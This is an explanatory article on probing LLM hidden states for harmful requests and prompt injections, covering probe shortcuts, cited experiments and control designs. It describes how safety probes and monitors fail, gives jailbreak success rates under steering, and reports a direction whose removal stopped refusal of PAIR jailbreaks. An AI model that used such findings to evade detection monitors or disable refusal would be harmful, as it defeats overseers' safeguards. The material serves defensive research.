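A probe can fail even when the hidden states contain exactly the information it needs. Suppose the first coordinate represents harm and the second represents sentence form. Every harmful training prompt is at $(1,3)$ and every harmless one is at $(-1,-3)$. The hard-margin SVM without a bias is $w=(0.1,0.3)$, which scores the two classes at $1$ and $-1$.

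A cleaned prompt has harmless content in the harmful prompts' form, so it lies at $(-1,3)$. Its score is

$$0.1\times(-1)+0.3\times 3=0.8,$$

and the SVM labels it harmful. A harmful prompt in the harmless form, at $(1,-3)$, scores $-0.8$ and escapes. Now add the cleaned prompt to the training data, labelled harmless. The constraints become $w_1+3w_2\ge 1$ and $w_1-3w_2\ge 1$, and the shortest solution is $w=(1,0)$. The SVM now uses only harm. The hidden states didn't change, but the normal rotated by 72 degrees because the training data no longer allowed the shortcut.

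Kale and Vishwanath (2026) did something similar with real models in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. A prompt injection is text in an email, web page or file that gives an AI agent instructions its user did not give. Researchers usually train injection probes on attacked conversations and take the negative examples from other moments in the same conversations. Kale and Vishwanath showed that seven numbers describing position and text length were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test, without using the model.

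They added two kinds of negative example. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. The table gives the median share of each kind that the probe wrongly flagged across six models.

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% |
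| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| With both | 16% | 9% |

Every row used the same classifier and layer. Clean twins mainly reduced the classifier's reliance on position, and only look-alikes did much to reduce its reliance on formatting. Researchers therefore need matched examples that target each shortcut they suspect.

The improvement didn't fully carry over to new applications. There, the probe trained with all the additions flagged only 6% of clean twins, but at the default threshold it caught only 58% of attacks without special formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Its AUROC on those attacks was higher (0.85 compared with 0.78), so part of the loss came from the threshold. The same data also improved a classifier that used only the text, so the better results don't show that a detector needs hidden states.

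The evidence for a better direction is mixed for harmful requests. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 benchmarks, training linear probes on several datasets at once and testing them on one they had left out. In one analysis of transfer between sources, AUROC was 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 in Qwen3.5-9B, but 0.74 in Gemma-4-12B. Adding an instruction to classify the message and reading the hidden state at its end raised Gemma's AUROC to 0.93. Asking for the meaningless labels A and B improved the ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign".

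This fits another result from Wang and colleagues, who asked three models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models classified 96.5% to 100% of each dataset correctly, so they can make the judgement, although it may not be easy to read at the last token unless the prompt asks for it. David and Fomin, who work for the security company Zenity, don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. They ranked every set of malicious prompts against the same pool of harmless ones, so recognising that pool's style could have helped the probe.

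*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a weaker result. Its probes clearly beat word-based classification on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but lost much of this advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes for deception and sycophancy transferred better when they could use only a few directions, derived from prompts that gave the model different personas. A linear probe on those directions is also a linear probe on the full hidden state, so the ordinary probe could have found the same solution, but its training data produced one that transferred less well.

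### More layers and more varied data

SIREN, a detector by Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, draws on all the layers. It works in four steps:

1. Average the hidden states over all tokens at each layer and train a linear probe with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
2. Keep the coordinates with the largest weights, which Jiao and colleagues call "safety neurons".
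3. Multiply each layer's coordinates by a weight based on the probe's validation F1.
4. Join the coordinates from all the layers and train a small neural network on them.

If layer $\ell$ has an F1 of $f_\ell$, its weight is

$$\alpha_\ell=\frac{f_\ell-f_{\min}}{f_{\max}-f_{\min}},$$

so the worst layer gets a weight of zero and the best a weight of one.

Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on seven safety datasets. On held-out prompts and replies from these datasets, its average F1 was 85.6% to 86.7% across four models. Dedicated safety classifiers built from the same models scored 70.7% to 83.4%. In Qwen3-4B, linear probes on single layers peaked at about 79% in the middle of the network, roughly 8 points below SIREN. Some of that gain may come from SIREN's use of a neural network instead of a linear classifier.

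The layer weights contributed little. Giving every layer equal weight lowered average F1 by only 1.3 points in both models tested. The largest gains from the weights, 3.8 and 4.5 points, were on OpenAI's moderation set. Geometry-Lite also gained more from combining layers than from choosing the best one.

SIREN transferred well to Think, a dataset it had not seen, made up of reasoning that models wrote in response to harmful prompts. Its F1 there was higher than the dedicated classifiers', by an average of 11.2 points for the models with about 8 billion parameters. This is evidence that hidden states support more than dataset-specific shortcuts. It is weaker evidence that SIREN detects harm itself, because the test didn't pair harmful texts with harmless texts of the same form. Wang and colleagues' cleaned prompts would be a useful additional test.

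### High scores before the model has learned anything

Olmo 3 7B is an open model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. Mean-difference directions separate harmful BeaverTails prompts from harmless Alpaca prompts with a very high AUROC even in the earliest checkpoints, whose weights are still close to random.

A model with random weights can't represent harm, but its hidden states still contain information about the words. Each token has its own random embedding, and the attention sublayers mix the embeddings of all the tokens in the prompt. A linear probe can weight some tokens and not others, much as a word-count classifier does. Rewriting the test prompts in different vocabulary lowered AUROC in the earliest copies to roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for some categories of harm. AUROC stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy, so the rewriting hadn't removed every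 cue.

The cleaned prompts from *False Sense of Security* provide better evidence. When the harmless test prompts kept the form of the harmful ones, AUROC was near chance at the start of training and tended to rise during training. Trained hidden states therefore contain useful information that random ones don't. That information could be about harmful intentions, or only about individual words, such as "bomb" being more dangerous than "bread".

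When a probe works in the early layers of a fully trained model, it is similarly unclear whether it detects harm or wording. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which of a model's internal features contribute to linear probes. For toxicity, features in the first layer already predicted the probe's margin, and the prediction remained stable through all the layers. The paper attributes this to a circuit based on particular words. If an SVM separates harmful from harmless prompts in the first few layers, alarming vocabulary is a simpler explanation than an early representation of harm.

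### Whether one direction is enough

Fitting one SVM to a mixture of harmful prompts assumes that different kinds of harm share a direction. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained separate linear probes for 55 categories of harm, such as employment scams and weapons, on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B. They collected the 55 weight vectors at each layer into a matrix and measured its effective rank, the smallest number of perpendicular directions that account for a chosen fraction of the vectors' total squared length. With that fraction set to 95%, the effective rank was 1 at every layer except the second-to-last.

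This looks like strong evidence for a single harm direction, but the design favours it. Each category had only 10 prompts, and the safe class for the probes was 10 prompts from Alpaca. Suppose each probe follows the mean difference. If $\mu_k$ is the average for category $k$, $\bar\mu$ the average over all the categories and $\mu_0$ the average for Alpaca, then

$$\mu_k-\mu_0=(\bar\mu-\mu_0)+(\mu_k-\bar\mu).$$

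The first term is the same for every category. It includes harm, but also any other difference between the harmful dataset and Alpaca, such as topic or phrasing. Let $a$ be the length of this shared part and $b$ the length of each category's own part, and suppose all these parts are roughly perpendicular. The first direction then accounts for

$$\frac{55a^2+b^2}{55(a^2+b^2)}$$

of the total. This reaches 95% when $a^2$ is about 19 times $b^2$. The result therefore does mean that the probes were almost parallel, but not that harm is what they had in common.

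Shah and colleagues also listed the words that most strongly activated some of the probes. For the weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19, nine of the top ten words were the same, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". When they combined all the probes and tested them on new datasets, average accuracy was only 65%.

They then removed each probe's direction from the hidden states and trained a new probe. Average accuracy fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87, and AUROC from 0.97 to 0.96, so the classes could still be separated without the original direction. But the remaining information could again be about source or wording, which can affect many directions at once.

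Steering along the dominant direction reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 94% to 50% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the rate stayed at 100% in Qwen2-7B. The direction therefore affects behaviour in at least one model, regardless of what it represents.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, avoided labelled probes when they searched for directions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse several kinds of jailbreak, recorded hidden states before and after this training, and fitted the linear map that best predicted the change:

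$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \mathbb E\,\bigl\|h_{\text{after}}-(W h_{\text{before}}+b)\bigr\|^2 .$$

They then decomposed $W-I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, into perpendicular directions ordered by size. The largest direction predicted refusal well in later layers and responded mainly to harmful subjects. Smaller directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks. At layer 14, one responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and tended to weaken the later refusal signal. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks.

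The clearest causal result came from removing a third small direction at layer 14, which responded to imaginary scenarios combined with a request to begin the reply agreeably. Without it, the model stopped refusing one type of jailbreak, PAIR, but still refused other types. An SVM trained on a mixture of jailbreaks would combine such features into one normal vector, so an edit along that vector would change them all together.

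Pan and colleagues also compared an ordinary probe with the best of the first 100 directions at each layer. The two had similar accuracy but were almost perpendicular, so they inferred that the probe combines several safety features. The removal experiment is stronger evidence, because choosing the best of 100 candidates favours a high score and nearly perpendicular directions are common in thousands of dimensions. All these directions come from one round of training against particular attacks, so they describe what that training changed, not every way the model represents harm. Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness directions for different categories of risk, which is separate evidence that one direction may not cover every kind of harm.

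### Adding a non-linear signal

Even several directions may not be enough if the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts is curved. The AlignTree detector (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) combines a refusal direction with non-linear SVMs. It trains an SVM at every layer for each of eight token positions, the first three and the last five, and keeps those with the best validation accuracy. A random forest, which averages many small decision trees, then combines the SVMs' outputs with the projections onto the refusal direction.

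The SVMs use a radial basis function kernel, which measures how close a new hidden state $h$ is to each training example:

$$f(h)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,y_i\,e^{-\gamma\|h-h_i\|^2}+b .$$

A nonlinear SVM's boundary can curve around groups of examples, so it has no single normal. The direction that changes the decision function $f$ fastest varies from one hidden state to another. A curved boundary may help with detection, but LLM-VA's weight edit could not use such an SVM directly.

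Goren and colleagues compared the full method with a version that used linear SVMs. The table shows how often two sets of attacks still succeeded, with the linear version first in each cell.

| Model | Requests for malware | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 61% / 4% | 43% / 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% / 5% | 18% / 18% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8% / 10% | 29% / 40% |

The non-linear SVMs were far better in one case, about equal in four, and worse for prompt injections in Gemma. These results give little reason to think that models generally represent harm non-linearly. The SVMs also learned from harmful benchmarks and harmless Alpaca prompts, so a flexible boundary could simply have fitted the differences between the datasets more closely. AlignTree almost never refused ordinary reasoning questions that the original models answered, but such questions rarely contain the alarming words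 that mislead probes.

### Controls for a per-layer SVM study

Each control below rules out a different explanation for a high score.

| Control | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Sentence form or length as the cue | Alarming words, if only the harmful prompts contain them |
| Random labels tied to the source | An equally good separation for any grouping of the sources | A cue common to all the harmful sources |
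| Bag-of-words baseline | Word counts as a sufficient explanation | Word order and style |
| Held-out source | Quirks of one dataset | Habits common to many benchmarks |
| Refits on resampled prompts | A direction or layer ranking that depends on a few prompts | A stable but irrelevant cue |

*Matched pairs* should contain realistic harmless requests. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a method that splits a harmful instruction into a sentence frame (such as "Write a tutorial on how to"), an action and an object. A language model then completes the frame with an action and object from an ordinary assistant dataset. This produces more natural requests than replacing "bomb" with a similar-sounding word. The pairs still differ in vocabulary, so the set also needs harmless prompts with alarming words and harmful prompts without them. Each pair should stay together in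 either the training data or the test data.

*Random labels* come from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which used them as a control for grammar probes. Hewitt and Liang gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned the random labels with 71.2%. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network.

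Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes for parts of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 points compared with 26.0. The first layer may therefore have scored slightly higher because word identity is easier to recover from it.

A safety probe needs a different version of the control, because prompts rarely repeat. If every prompt had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new prompts, and the control would score about 50% at every layer. The labels therefore have to depend on something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that might exploit a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another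 shuffles the real labels within each position.

For LLM-VA, the obvious thing to test is whether the SVMs detect which dataset an input came from rather than whether it is harmful. The four datasets, two harmful and two harmless, can be divided into two pairs in three ways. One division separates harmful from harmless, and the other two each put one harmful and one harmless dataset on either side. If SVMs separate all three divisions equally well, high accuracy on the first is little evidence that they detect harm.

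*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for Hewitt and Liang's control task is a pure memoriser. A low score on random labels shows that a probe can't easily memorise, but not that the probe uses the intended property on the real task.

A *bag-of-words baseline* should use the same training and test prompts as the SVM, including the matched pairs and the held-out source. A classifier that uses prompt length and punctuation is a useful second baseline. At each layer, the gap between the SVM and the better baseline is more informative than the SVM's score alone. If the gap is near zero, the hidden states have added nothing measurable on that test, although the SVM may still use different information from the baseline.

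*Holding out a source* works best when the researcher leaves out a harmful and a harmless dataset together, because otherwise the probe can recognise the familiar one. The results should include AUROC and the error rates at a threshold chosen without the held-out data. LLM-VA's small average gain on new benchmarks is a reason to run this test on its benign vectors as well as on the edited models.

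Refitting the probes on resampled prompts tests whether the direction and the choice of layer are stable. Accuracy alone can't show this, since *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that harm directions rotated by up to 35 degrees between a base model and its successors while AUROC stayed about the same. For each refit, the researcher should record the angle between its normal and those from the other refits, and which sublayers they would select by score.

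The resampling method affects the angle between the normals of two SVM probes. A bootstrap sample has as many prompts as the original set, drawn with repeats, so it includes about 63% of the distinct prompts. When the hidden states are pure noise, a hard-margin SVM gives every distinct prompt about the same weight, so the normals from two bootstrap samples have a cosine of about 0.63. The resulting angle of about 51 degrees could be mistaken for partial agreement. The split-half check described earlier avoids this because its two halves share no prompts, so pure noise would give an angle close to 90 degrees.
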